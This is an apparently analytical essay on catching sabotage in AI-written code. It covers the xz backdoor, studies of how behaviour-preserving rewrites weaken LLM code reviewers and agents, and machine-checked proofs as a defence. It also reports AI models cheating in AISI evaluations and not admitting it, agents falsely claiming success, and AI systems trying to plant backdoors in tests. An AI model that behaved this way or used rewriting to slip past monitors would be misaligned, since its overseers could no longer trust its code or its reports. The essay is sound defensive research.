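IEEE S&P objected because the maintainers had not agreed to take part in the experiment, were deceived and were never debriefed, and because it risked putting bugs into critical software. It thought a controlled experiment on a simulated project would have been at least as informative and much less risky. Wu and Lu replied that they were studying a process, not individuals, that they had stopped the flawed patches before anyone merged them, and that their university's ethics board had ruled that the experiment was not human research. IEEE S&P found that the board had received too little detail about the experiment. Wu and Lu withdrew the paper. In the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), their department apologised for an "inappropriately designed" project.

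The aftermath is better evidence about human review than the experiment itself. It showed that even experienced maintainers could not easily tell sabotage from poor work, and that a false alarm took dozens of people to resolve. In April 2021, another researcher at the university sent Linux a faulty patch, which he said was based on the output of a new analysis tool. *Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers* (Edge, 2021) reported that the senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman took it for further sabotage and prepared to remove 190 earlier patches from the university. The Linux Foundation's advisory board later found that the recent patches appeared to be in good faith. Most of the suspect patches turned out to be acceptable, and 42 were still due for removal when *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith* (destinyland) summarised the review. The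 board thanked 85 developers for their part in it, according to a reader's comment on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021).

### Defences after xz

On 28 March 2024, Arch Linux stopped using the released package and began building xz 5.6.1 directly from the repository. The Haiku operating system switched to copies of the repository two days later. Building from the repository leaves out anything that exists only in the package. Another attacker could put the whole backdoor in the repository, but anyone who read the changes would then have a chance to see it.

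Reproducible builds make this kind of check more powerful. A build is reproducible if everyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets the same file, bit for bit. Independent builders can then confirm that a program came from its published source. The idea is older than the attack, and Tan's second patch to xz, in November 2021, fixed an apparent problem with reproducible builds. Reproducibility alone would not have exposed the backdoor, because everyone who built the tampered package in the same way would have got the same backdoored library. To expose it, at least one of them would have had to build from the repository instead.

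Provenance, a signed record of where and how someone built a package, is a related defence with a similar limit. Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* describes a JavaScript package whose malicious release had valid provenance.

*Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* proposes requiring two out of three trusted people to sign each release, though its analysis of xz is only theoretical. A second signer who checked the package could have stopped Tan. But according to *Wolves in the Repository* (2025), a single developer managed xz, and its chat channel had around ten active members. A project of that size may not have three qualified people, and an attacker with several fake identities could try to become more than one of the signers.

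On 5 March, more than three weeks before the backdoor was discovered, systemd's developers merged a patch that removed systemd's link to xz. It was one of several changes meant to reduce how much other software systemd loads. Once distributors adopted it, the backdoor would apparently have had no route into sshd, even if nobody had discovered it.

### Has AI review caught anything similar?

No public report from 2025 or 2026 seems to credit an AI reviewer with first finding a backdoor of this kind in a real project. The closest evidence is a test on xz after its backdoor had been discovered. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) compiled version 5.6.0 and the earlier version 5.4.7, had language models summarise the differences between the compiled libraries, and asked the models whether the summaries described something malicious.

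| Model that wrote the summary | GPT-5's verdict | GPT-5 mini's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Malicious | Malicious |
| GPT-5 mini | Malicious | Benign |

Comparing compiled libraries makes sense because it covers whatever the build process adds, which a review of the repository doesn't cover. GPT-5 mini's summary contained enough for GPT-5 to recognise the backdoor, so the weaker model failed to judge correctly what it had found. But this was only one backdoor, and it had been public for more than a year, so the models may have learned about it in training. The researchers also knew which two versions of the library to compare, while a monitor in March 2024 would have had to pick them out from thousands of ordinary updates.

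AI systems have tried to plant backdoors in open-source projects during tests (The Hacker News, *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing*, 2026; Gooding, *New AISI Report Details How GPT-6 Astra Turned CTF Challenges*, 2026).

### How far one discovery can be generalised

Finding one backdoor doesn't show how many others people have missed, just as the malware that security companies catch doesn't show how much they miss. Backdoors that cause no delay or errors are less likely to be found.

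Luck played a part. If the search through memory had taken five milliseconds instead of half a second, Freund might never have noticed it. The day before he reported the backdoor, Debian had updated xz to 5.6.1 in its development version.

Luck was only part of the reason the backdoor was found. It had to work inside a large program that its author didn't control, on many differently configured computers, and it caused memory errors as well as delays. Tan had to replace it within two weeks. Other backdoors that add complicated code to an existing program will probably have side effects too. A company can look for these by comparing its whole system's running time, memory use and errors before and after each change.

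This does little against simpler sabotage. The clean-up script that deletes records too early runs as fast as a correct one and causes no memory errors. An AI generator that writes a company's code can make a change like that as part of its normal work, without first spending two years gaining a maintainer's trust.

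## How well language models judge rewritten code

The xz test covered only one backdoor. Researchers test AI reviewers more systematically by taking programs with known flaws, rewriting them without changing their behaviour, and comparing a model's answers on the two versions. A model is robust if its score hardly changes. Most of these tests use accidental flaws, such as memory errors, because public databases list thousands of them.

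### Accuracy and robustness on single functions

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, surveyed 149 papers on the security of AI coding tools and ran their own test. They gave seven models 100 flawed and 100 sound functions in C and C++. Six were general language models: Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-235B, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and o3. The seventh, UniXcoder, is an older kind of code model that they had trained on other functions from the same collection.

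On the unchanged functions, UniXcoder had an F1 score of about 0.85 and the language models scored between 0.61 and 0.66. After the rewriting, accuracy changed on average by about 4% for GPT-4o, 6% for UniXcoder and 19% for Llama 4 and Gemini. A 19% fall would take a model from 65% accuracy to about 53%, and guessing would get 50% on a set that is half flawed. Wu and colleagues give no separate false-positive rates, but one of their changes made Qwen3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini more likely to call code flawed, which can cause false alarms, and the other models less likely to, which can cause misses.

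Wu and colleagues found little correlation between accuracy on unchanged code and robustness, but this is only weak evidence that the two are unrelated. With seven models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant, and the six language models scored so similarly on unchanged code that any relationship would be hard to detect. UniXcoder was the most accurate and the second most robust. Still, a company that picked Gemini over GPT-4o for its score on unchanged code would have got a much less robust monitor, so it would need to test robustness separately.

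### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A model can be right by luck when it calls a program flawed, so Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also checked the models' explanations in *Beyond True or False*. They gave ten models 114 real pieces of flawed code and the repaired version of each. Of the models' 2,394 correct verdicts, 725 (30.3%) came with a wrong explanation. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly flagged a function but blamed a harmless line and praised the flawed one as "good practice", so a developer who followed its advice would have left the flaw in place.

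GPT-5 graded the explanations. The researchers checked 400 of its grades by hand and disagreed with 9% of the "wrong" grades and 1.5% of the "right" ones, so the true share of wrong explanations is probably a little below 30%.

No model correctly judged both the flawed and the repaired version in more than 30% of pairs. A code monitor has much the same task, because a sabotaged program may differ from the unsabotaged version by only a line or two.

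For the rewriting test, Lu and colleagues switched to 100 small programs from the Juliet Test Suite, a public collection of deliberately simple examples. They applied 26 kinds of behaviour-preserving change but left the flawed lines unchanged. Every altered program had to compile, and two people checked that it still behaved the same way. The model had to look for any flaw in one version of the test, and say whether the program had a named type of flaw in the other. The scores below are F1 scores in percent, and a correct flag counts only if the explanation is also right.

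| Model | Any flaw, before | Any flaw, after | Named type, before | Named type, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 89.1 | 72.1 | 88.7 | 65.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.0 | 57.8 | 86.7 | 71.1 |
| Grok-4 | 69.2 | 23.6 | 92.8 | 72.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.1 | 22.9 | 96.0 | 80.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.0 | 24.1 | 51.5 | 57.8 |
| Average of all ten | 53.5 | 26.8 | 62.0 | 47.5 |

The other five models were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3. The average score halved with the open question. It fell by 26.7 percentage points, which the paper describes as 26.7%.

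The false-alarm counts here are calculated from the paper's other figures, because it doesn't list them for this test. With the open question, Gemini wrongly flagged 22 of about 50 sound programs before the rewriting and 41 afterwards. Claude Sonnet 4 is the only model whose score rose. It explicitly identified the changes, so Lu and colleagues suggest that its developer may have trained it to resist them. But its false alarms rose from 25 to 49, which is nearly every sound program, so it may have been flagging anything that looked rewritten. If so, it would reject most unusual code when used as a monitor, including code produced by legitimate tools.

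The size of these drops is uncertain. When Lu and colleagues prepared the altered programs, they also removed comments and names that gave the answer away, but they don't make clear whether the "before" scores come from programs that still had these hints. If they do, part of the drop comes from losing the hints rather than from the rewriting.

### Agents working on whole codebases

An agent is a language model connected to software, often called a scaffold, that lets it search files and run commands. Agents can look for evidence outside a single function, so they might judge rewritten code better.

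Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this on repairs in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*. They took 54 real bug reports and feature requests from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, and wrote a program that randomly rewrites parts of the codebase. Each agent worked on each task 20 times with the original code and 20 times with rewritten code, using a new variant each time. They ran Qwen 3.6-27B, Kimi K2.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and MiniMax M2.5 in two scaffolds each, for a total of 17,280 runs.

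The success rate fell in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, by at most 6.7 percentage points. The fall was statistically significant in six of them, whereas chance alone would produce about one significant result in 16. The effects are small, and three tasks account for about two thirds of the 6.7-point drop. Where success barely changed, the agents often cost more to run, by up to 23%.

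The models' ranking depended on the scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen lost only 0.2 points in mini-SWE-agent, a simple scaffold, but 5.2 points in OpenCode, where it was the least robust of the four models. Claude Opus 4.5 had the largest drop of all in mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Pro, but the smallest of the four in OpenCode on the same tasks. A robustness score for a model alone is therefore a poor guide to the robustness of a monitor built on it. The company has to test the complete monitor and retest it when the scaffold changes.

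Repairing a reported bug is easier than monitoring in one respect, because the agent already knows roughly what is wrong. In *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave newer agents a task closer to a monitor's. The agents received a codebase with a known security flaw but no description of it, and had to produce an input that crashed the program. The study tested nine combinations of model and scaffold, using Claude Mythos 5.2, Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also rewrote the code, making the kinds of changes that developers make during ordinary maintenance. The researchers then compared the original and rewritten versions on the project's own tests and on inputs collected over 48 hours of automated testing, and confirmed that the flaw remained.

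Across the nine combinations, average success fell from 32.8% to 19.1%. GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex scaffold started highest of those reported individually and fell from 63.3% to 36.8%. GPT-6 Sol ran in three scaffolds:

| Scaffold for GPT-6 Sol | Original code | Rewritten code |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 53.3% | 32.2% |
| Claude Code | 30.0% | 16.7% |
| DeepSeek Harness | 20.0% | 11.5% |

The scaffold made a bigger difference than the rewriting. GPT-6 Sol did better on rewritten code in Codex than on the original code in either of the other scaffolds.

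The test includes no flawless codebases, so it can't measure a false-positive rate, but the agents often reported success wrongly. Of 109 failed runs by GPT-5.6 Sol that were examined more closely, 20% ran out of budget and the other 80% ended with the agent submitting an input that triggered nothing. These false reports would be easy to discard because a program can easily check for a crash, but a report that a script deletes records too early is much harder to check.

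Zhu and colleagues present their result as good news because software owners could rewrite their code to slow down attackers who search it with AI agents. The agents' weakness on rewritten code also affects owners who use them as monitors.

### Recognising equivalent programs

A company might also show a model the old and new versions of some code and ask whether they do the same thing. *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 2,400 pairs of programs, half of them equivalent, so guessing would score 50%. The best of 17 models, o3-mini, scored 78.0%, and the average was 62.8%. Asking models to reason step by step hardly helped, and GPT-4o's score fell from 65.0% to 62.5%.

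The overall scores conceal a strong bias. In two of the six categories, compilers or similar tools had restructured the programs heavily, and the models tended to call such pairs different even when they were equivalent:

| Model | Graphics programs: equivalent pairs recognised | Graphics programs: different pairs recognised | Machine-level programs: equivalent pairs recognised | Machine-level programs: different pairs recognised |
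|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 27.5% | 90.5% | 69.5% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.0% | 94.0% | 57.5% | 99.0% |
| o1-mini | 2.5% | 99.0% | 50.0% | 98.5% |

If used to screen rewritten graphics code, o3-mini would have rejected almost three quarters of the honest rewrites. That might be acceptable if it also caught sabotaged ones, but the graphics category did not test this. Its nonequivalent pairs came from unrelated programs, which are easy to tell apart, whereas a sabotaged rewrite would closely resemble the original. In a small follow-up, Li and colleagues took a pair that o3-mini had correctly called equivalent and broke one of the programs in two subtle ways. The model still called both broken versions equivalent, and noticed the problem only after a hint about where to look.

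These models date from early 2025 or before. A later version of the benchmark covered 19 models, and the best scores in its two hardest categories were 63.8% and 76.2%. In *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations*, Oza, Govil and colleagues (2026) built a similar test by applying random sequences of changes to pairs of programs. Even simple changes significantly lowered the performance of leading models, and performance fell further when the two programs in a pair were written in different programming languages.

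Models from late 2026 do better, at least on short programs. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (Wang, Miltner and Chen, 2026) tested five models on 200 pairs of equivalent programs, written in two small languages invented for the test so that the models couldn't rely on familiar conventions. The models had to judge whether the programs in each pair were equivalent and, separately, write a proof that software could check step by step.

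| Model | Correct verdicts | Accepted proofs, first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 100% | 94% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 40% |
| Opus 5.5 | 91% | 54.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 86.5% | 53% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 78.5% | 40.5% |

All the pairs were equivalent, so a model that always answered "equivalent" would have scored 100%. The verdicts therefore don't show how often models approve a rewrite that behaves differently, which is the most worrying error for a monitor. Closer evidence comes from the models' judgments of individual steps in their own proofs, where they accepted 27 (6.6%) of the 411 steps that an automatic solver had shown to be false.

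The proofs also showed that a correct verdict can rest on faulty reasoning. In one pair, both programs compute a row of a fractal image. Opus 5.5 correctly called them equivalent, but its proof claimed that two variables have the same values in both programs at the start of every round of a loop. In an example the researchers worked out by hand, the variables start the second round as 0 and 0 in one program and 5 and 0 in the other. The difference happens to be harmless here because the second program resets its values a moment later, but a similar difference in a sabotaged pair might not be.

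### Surface cues or harder code?

Researchers mostly interpret these falls as evidence that models rely on surface cues, such as familiar names and layouts, instead of working out what the code does. Lu and colleagues argue that any fall in their test shows this directly, since the flawed lines never changed. That conclusion is too strong, because a person who can read code would also take longer to find the same flawed line in code that is longer or oddly written.

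Difficulty explains some of the results well. Mahmud and colleagues found that agents read more text at each step after the rewriting, as one would expect if they had more to work through. But length doesn't explain everything. *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (2026) tested detectors that look for code with the same function, and compared two kinds of rewriting that made the code about 4.35 times as long with the same number of edits. One lowered the detectors' F1 by 70 points and the other by 48. Both falls are large, so length may still have contributed.

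GPT-5.6 Sol still did worse on rewritten code than on the original when given more effort, which suggests that difficulty alone doesn't explain the gap. When Zhu and colleagues gave it four times the usual budget, the gap was 19.8 points. At the highest reasoning setting, it was 25.1 points. Failed runs produced an average of 7,091 tokens (pieces of words), compared with 8,685 for successful runs. The agent seems to have settled on a wrong answer early, which a larger budget does not prevent.

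Another result fits neither reading very well. Zhu and colleagues also applied four of their changes in reverse. If a change makes code harder to understand, the opposite change should make it easier, but the models did worse after either one. This suggests that the original code was special in some way.

Models may score lower on rewritten code because they relied on having memorized the original. Most of these tests use public code, and a model may have seen the original, or even a discussion of its flaw, during training. *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) interprets the lower scores of several small models on rewritten bugs this way, though its samples were too small to separate the effects of different changes reliably. If this explanation is right, a monitor's performance at catching sabotage would resemble the lower scores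 even on undisguised code, because the code would be newly generated and the monitor would have no memory of it.

The other possible explanation is the choice of tasks. Zhu and colleagues used only flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had already found within 20 minutes, and Mahmud and colleagues chose tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 could solve. Suppose that each way of writing a program makes a flaw slightly easier or harder for an agent to find, more or less at random. Selecting programs that the agent solved in their original form then favors forms that happen to make the flaw easier to find, and almost any rewriting will lose that advantage. This would exaggerate the average harm from rewriting, but it would not make the monitor any more reliable, because whether it found a flaw would still depend on how the program happened to be written.

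Whether a model finds a flaw can depend on luck. Zhu and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol on successive versions of real projects, with the same flaw present in every version of a project. Its result often flipped from one version to the next, even though the developers had made only routine changes. In Mongoose, a networking library, it found the flaw in one version and missed it in the next, although the two versions behaved identically.

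The company's best response depends on which reading is right. If the code is just hard to follow, the company can ask the generator for plainer code or pay for a longer review. If the verdict depends on luck or surface cues, a generator that can submit many versions will eventually get one through, much as malware writers do when they can test against a scanner. Limiting resubmissions would then matter more than spending more on review.

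### Training on variants, running code and other remedies

The obvious remedy is to train the model on rewritten code, which researchers had tried well before the current models. Risse and Böhme pointed out in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (2023) that, in earlier studies, training on one kind of change consistently improved results on programs altered in the same way. This doesn't show that the model will cope with a kind of change it wasn't trained on. Antivirus companies had a similar problem with detectors that handled known disguises but failed on new ones. Oza and colleagues also improved their models' scores on altered pairs with extra training, but a fair test of this remedy would have to reserve some kinds of change for the final evaluation.

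Lu and colleagues trained a model to lay out its reasoning as a network of steps, each of which must state which earlier steps it depends on, making the explanation easier for a reviewer to check. Their model, which has only eight billion parameters, scored 78.9% for correct reasoning when told the type of flaw, compared with 76.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But better reasoning about ordinary flaws does not show that a model is robust to rewriting.

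Letting the model run code should help in principle, because behaviour-preserving changes don't affect what a program does when it runs. Zhu and colleagues' agents could run commands, but their success rate still fell by two fifths on average. Running a program only helps if the agent picks an input that exposes the flaw, and it has to choose that input by reading the code. Sandboxes have the same limit with rare triggers.

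An agent can also try to undo the rewriting before it looks for flaws. Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol four times the usual budget for this step alone and told it which kind of change they had applied. Its success rose by only 3.5 points on average and stayed 30.1 points below its level on the original code. This is consistent with the earlier finding that most models judged disguised code less accurately after trying to restore it.

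Naming the type of flaw helped more than any of these. In the test by Lu and colleagues, it raised the average score by about 21 points on rewritten programs, compared with 9 points on the originals. A monitor could use this by asking about one type of harm at a time, but this would add false alarms. With the type named, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged about one in ten sound programs after the rewriting. If it asked 20 such questions about each program, and the errors were independent, about 88% of sound programs would receive at least one false alarm. Real errors would overlap, so the true figure would be lower. The company would still need to choose its questions carefully, and it would miss any harm it didn't ask about.

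Feedback from a checker had the largest effect in the test by Wang and colleagues. When software pointed out the faulty steps and the models could revise their proofs, the share of accepted proofs rose from 56.4% to 79.7%, and from 54.5% to 97.5% for Opus 5.5. The checker can find faulty steps because it has an exact statement of what the two programs must have in common, which a reviewer of new code usually lacks.

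### Monitors of AI agents in use

The operators of a monitor that watches agents at work don't have an answer key, as they would with a benchmark, so they have to estimate how much the monitor misses. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how AISI did this for a monitor that looks for cheating.

AISI tests how well AI models can hack into simulated computer systems. Some models break the rules of these tests, for example by searching the internet for the solution or attacking the software that runs the test. A language model monitor reads the full record of each run, including the tested model's reasoning where AISI has access to it, and labels the runs and actions that break the rules. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives. It also ran the monitor on cases of cheating that people had identified,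 to estimate how often it misses cheating.

If people find 100 cases and the monitor flags 90 of them, its estimated miss rate is 10%. But the estimate covers only the kinds of cheating that people can find, so it leaves out any case that both they and the monitor missed. AISI doesn't report the monitor's error rates, and it calls its counts of cheating lower bounds. Every model it analysed attempted to cheat at least some of the time.

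The tested models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos Preview, didn't consistently admit to cheating when asked, so asking them was not a reliable way to detect it. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. They described cheating as wrong less than half the time, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. AISI doesn't claim that the models meant to deceive anyone, and some of them may have misunderstood the rules. But it worries that more capable models could try harder to hide cheating, which would make the cases identified by hand a worse guide to what the monitor misses.

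This kind of rule-breaking is in one way closer to sabotage than a memory error is, because the model chose the action. But the monitor had written rules and a record of every action, which is more evidence than a monitor gets from finished code alone.

It is unclear how long such records will remain useful. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* summarises a report the institute published in May 2026, based on a literature review and 25 interviews with experts from AI companies, government, charities and universities. The report concludes that current oversight methods largely work for today's systems but depend on properties that may not last, such as models reasoning in readable text. It lists more than twenty ways oversight could get worse, and some of the decline could go unnoticed because few developers routinely track the properties it depends on.

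The experts disagreed about whether watching an AI system's actions and blocking or undoing suspicious ones is enough. Interviews can't settle that, and they are better evidence of what specialists expect than of what monitors catch. If models did stop reasoning in readable text, though, reviewers of AI-written code would have to rely more on the code itself, and the robustness results apply to that kind of review.

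### Why accidental flaws are a poor substitute for sabotage

Almost all the scores in these tests concern accidental flaws. They are the best data available, but sabotage differs from accidental flaws in ways that could make a monitor perform worse or better.

A benchmark of accidental bugs can overstate how well a monitor catches sabotage, because a saboteur can choose which flaws to insert. If a monitor catches 95% of one kind of flaw and 40% of another, its average on a benchmark depends on how common each kind is, but a saboteur who knows the difference will use only the second. A saboteur can also choose how to rewrite the code. Mahmud and colleagues chose their variants at random and regard the resulting drops in performance as lower bounds, because an adversary who learned from the agent's failures could cause larger ones. Lu and colleagues kept the flawed lines fixed, whereas a saboteur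 could rewrite those too.

Accidental flaws tend to break general rules. Reading past the end of a memory block is wrong in every program, so a model can learn to recognise it from examples in other projects. A sabotaged clean-up script that deletes records after twenty days instead of thirty breaks no general rule, so a model that found every memory error in a benchmark might still have no reason to flag it. In many benchmarks, half the code samples are flawed, but real sabotage is probably rare, so false alarms matter more in practice.

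Some differences make the monitor's task easier. Sabotage, unlike a programmer's mistake, has a purpose, perhaps to take effect at a particular time or for a particular person. The code that arranges this can look out of place, as the unused test files in xz did, whereas a mistake may have nothing around it to attract attention. The models Lu and colleagues tested had to explain the exact flaw, but a monitor only has to rate the code suspicious enough for someone to ask why it is there.

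## Code that arrives with a machine-checked proof

Most monitors look for signs of harm and accept code when they find none. A company can instead accept code only if it comes with a proof that it has a stated property. The AI that writes the code then has the harder job of producing the proof, and the company only has to check it. Disguising the code doesn't help a saboteur, because a program that lacks the property has no valid proof, however the code is written.

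### Necula's proof-carrying code

Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, worked out this arrangement for code from strangers, such as an outside program that wants to run inside the core of an operating system. It has four steps:

1. The recipient publishes a safety policy. The policy lists the operations a program may perform, the conditions that must hold before each one, and what the program and the recipient may assume about each other.
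2. The author compiles the program and finds a proof that it obeys the policy. This can take a long time and need human help, but it happens only once.
3. The recipient works out from the delivered code what the author had to prove, and a small program called a proof checker confirms that the proof establishes exactly that. A proof about some other program therefore fails.
4. If the proof is valid, the recipient can run the program as often as it likes without further checks.

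The recipient has to trust its own policy and checking software, but not the author, the compiler or the tool that found the proof. Necula's proof rules were simple enough that a basic checker took only a couple of pages of code. If someone tampers with the program or the proof, either the check fails or the altered program still obeys the policy. A digital signature shows only who sent the code, not whether it obeys the policy, and the attacker behind the xz backdoor had a genuine key.

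Proofs can also make programs faster. Necula used them for packet filters, which select the network messages an application receives. The filters ran ten times as fast as equivalent ones in the usual filter language, which checks every memory access while the filter runs.

### Proving that an array index stays in range

An array is a numbered row of memory slots, and reading past its end is a common security bug. Suppose the policy says that a program may read slot k of an array only if k is at least 0 and less than the array's length. This program adds up the first n slots of array a:

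```
i = 0
total = 0
while i < n:
    total = total + a[i]
    i = i + 1
```

The recipient promises that n will never exceed the length of a. The array can have any length, so no set of tests covers every case. A proof can, by using a loop invariant, which is a statement that is true at the start of every round. Here the invariant is "i is at least 0", and the proof has three parts:

- The invariant is true at the beginning, because i is 0.
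- Every read is in range. By the invariant, i is at least 0. The loop continues only while i is less than n, and n is at most the array's length, so i is less than the length.
- Each round keeps the invariant true, because adding 1 to a number that is at least 0 gives another such number.

On a real computer, the last part needs more care, because adding 1 to the largest number a variable can hold can produce a negative number. That can't happen here, because i is less than n before the addition, so afterwards it is at most n, which fits.

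Suppose a saboteur changes `<` to `<=`. If n and the array's length are both 10, the last round reads slot 10, but the slots are numbered 0 to 9. The second part of the proof then fails, and no other proof can replace it while the program still reads slot 10.

An honest generator may also fail to find a proof, for example when the index comes from a complicated calculation. Necula proposes inserting a check that stops the program if the index is out of range. This makes the proof easy but slows the program slightly.

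### Safe programs that the checker refuses

Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such a checker, because the checker may accept a program that comes with a proof and reject an equivalent program that doesn't.

For example, suppose programs A and B both take any even number above 2, however large. A ignores the number and reads slot 0 of an array. B looks for two primes that add up to the number, and reads slot 0 if it finds them and slot −1 if it doesn't. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the two programs always do the same thing and both are safe. But a proof that B is safe would also prove the conjecture, so the checker will reject B until someone proves it.

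An honest generator can submit A instead. A saboteur gains nothing from submitting many versions, provided the policy and the checking software contain no mistakes.

For a long time, the main obstacle was the work of writing proofs. Necula doubted that the method would work for programs of realistic size, and hoped that compilers could generate the proofs instead. In December 2025, Kleppmann still described formal verification (proving mathematically that software meets a specification) as "a bit of a fringe pursuit", but expected AI to bring it into the mainstream (*Prediction*, 2025).

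### The proofs for 123 open-source libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a company that specialises in machine-checked proofs. Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing, or running software on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a small program that passes the input to the library. This gave Anthropic and Theorem a ready-made specification, that the program should not crash on any input. A proof covers every input up to a chosen size, including those a fuzzer might not try.

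According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved for each of the 239 entry points that the program exits normally on every input under 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. A proof checker called Rocq confirmed the proofs. The work took a few weeks and covered about two entry points per library.

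The guarantee has clear limits:

| Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|
| Code that the 239 entry points use | The rest of each library |
| Inputs under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| Programs with a single thread, which do one thing at a time | Programs that do several things at once |
| Programs compiled for RISC-V processors, with a fixed amount of memory and a model of Linux | The same library compiled for other processors |
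| Crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks | Wrong results |

Each limit leaves room for sabotage. A library that misbehaved only on inputs of 65 MB or more could have a perfectly valid proof.

Claude also found and patched bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. A proof that needed such a patch covers only the patched code, so anyone still running the old version has no guarantee. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes, along with the specifications of the programs that Claude couldn't prove. Anthropic has a commercial interest in Claude, but that matters less here than in most company reports because outsiders can run the published proofs through a checker.

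It is unclear how long Claude's proofs are. Smith (2026) reports 180 million lines in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, while Keles (2026) reports a billion in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. No person could read either amount, but nobody needs to because the checker verifies the proofs.

### Comparison with seL4 and Signal

The best-known earlier example is seL4, an operating system kernel. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the effort at 20 person-years, for 200,000 lines of proof about 8,700 lines of code. That is far more work than the few weeks spent on the 123 libraries, but the seL4 proofs also establish much more, because they show that the kernel does what its specification requires. In August 2026, Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on these proofs, completed another one for AArch64, a common type of processor. It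 shows that a program running on seL4 can't learn information without authorisation, subject to a list of assumptions.

A program can run without crashing and still do the wrong thing. For example, the clean-up script that deletes records too early would pass the test that Anthropic and Theorem used.

In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind and Google used AI to prove properties of the messaging app Signal's code that are closer to what users care about. One is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys still can't read earlier messages. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the proof covers a small program built around Signal's library for one-to-one messaging, not the whole library.

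The Signal project divides the work much as Necula did. AI agents write the proofs, and a checker called Lean accepts them only if they prove the approved specification. The 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, including the specification and a description of how the processor works. That is 0.4% of the total, but three times as long as seL4's code. A reviewer reading 200 lines an hour would need 130 hours to read those 26,000 lines.

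### Proving that a rewrite matches its original

When a generator rewrites existing code, the original can serve as the specification. The company then only has to require that the new version do the same thing as the original, without describing what that is.

When a compiler optimises a program, it rewrites the code and must preserve the program's behaviour. One way to ensure this is to prove once that the compiler is correct for all programs, as the developers of the CompCert compiler did. Another is translation validation, in which a separate tool tries to prove, after each compilation, that the output matches the input. The compiler can then contain bugs, as long as the tool catches any incorrect output they cause.

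The loop and the formula n(n+1)/2, which both add up the numbers from 1 to n, show how such a proof works. The invariant is that after i rounds, the loop's total is i(i+1)/2. This is true at the start, when both are 0. The next round adds i+1, which gives

i(i+1)/2 + (i+1) = (i+1)(i+2)/2.

That is the same formula with i+1 in place of i, so the invariant stays true, and after n rounds the total is n(n+1)/2.

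In 32-bit arithmetic, the formula gives wrong results for large n, so a validator would correctly reject the rewrite unless the specification excluded those values.

A validator can also reject equivalent programs if it can't find the right invariant. The generator can help by supplying the proof, as the models did in the tests by Wang, Miltner and Chen.

Theorem's *lf-lean* applies the idea on a larger scale, to translations from Rocq into Lean. People define once what counts as a correct translation, and software turns that definition into a specification for each new piece, so the amount of human oversight stays the same however much code the AI translates. Theorem reports that the method was 350 times as fast as verifying the translations by hand. It works because every translation has the same goal, whereas each new program feature needs its own specification.

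### Bun's million checks and 19 regressions

Most large rewrites rely on tests instead of proofs. One example is the rewrite of Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside a web browser. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how up to 64 copies of Claude at a time converted 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns it.

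Bun's tests were written in a third language, so the same tests could check both versions. On one Linux system, the tests made 1,386,826 individual checks. Other copies of Claude reviewed every line, with instructions to look for reasons it was wrong. Sumner merged the new version only after it passed every test on all six supported platforms, with no tests deleted or skipped.

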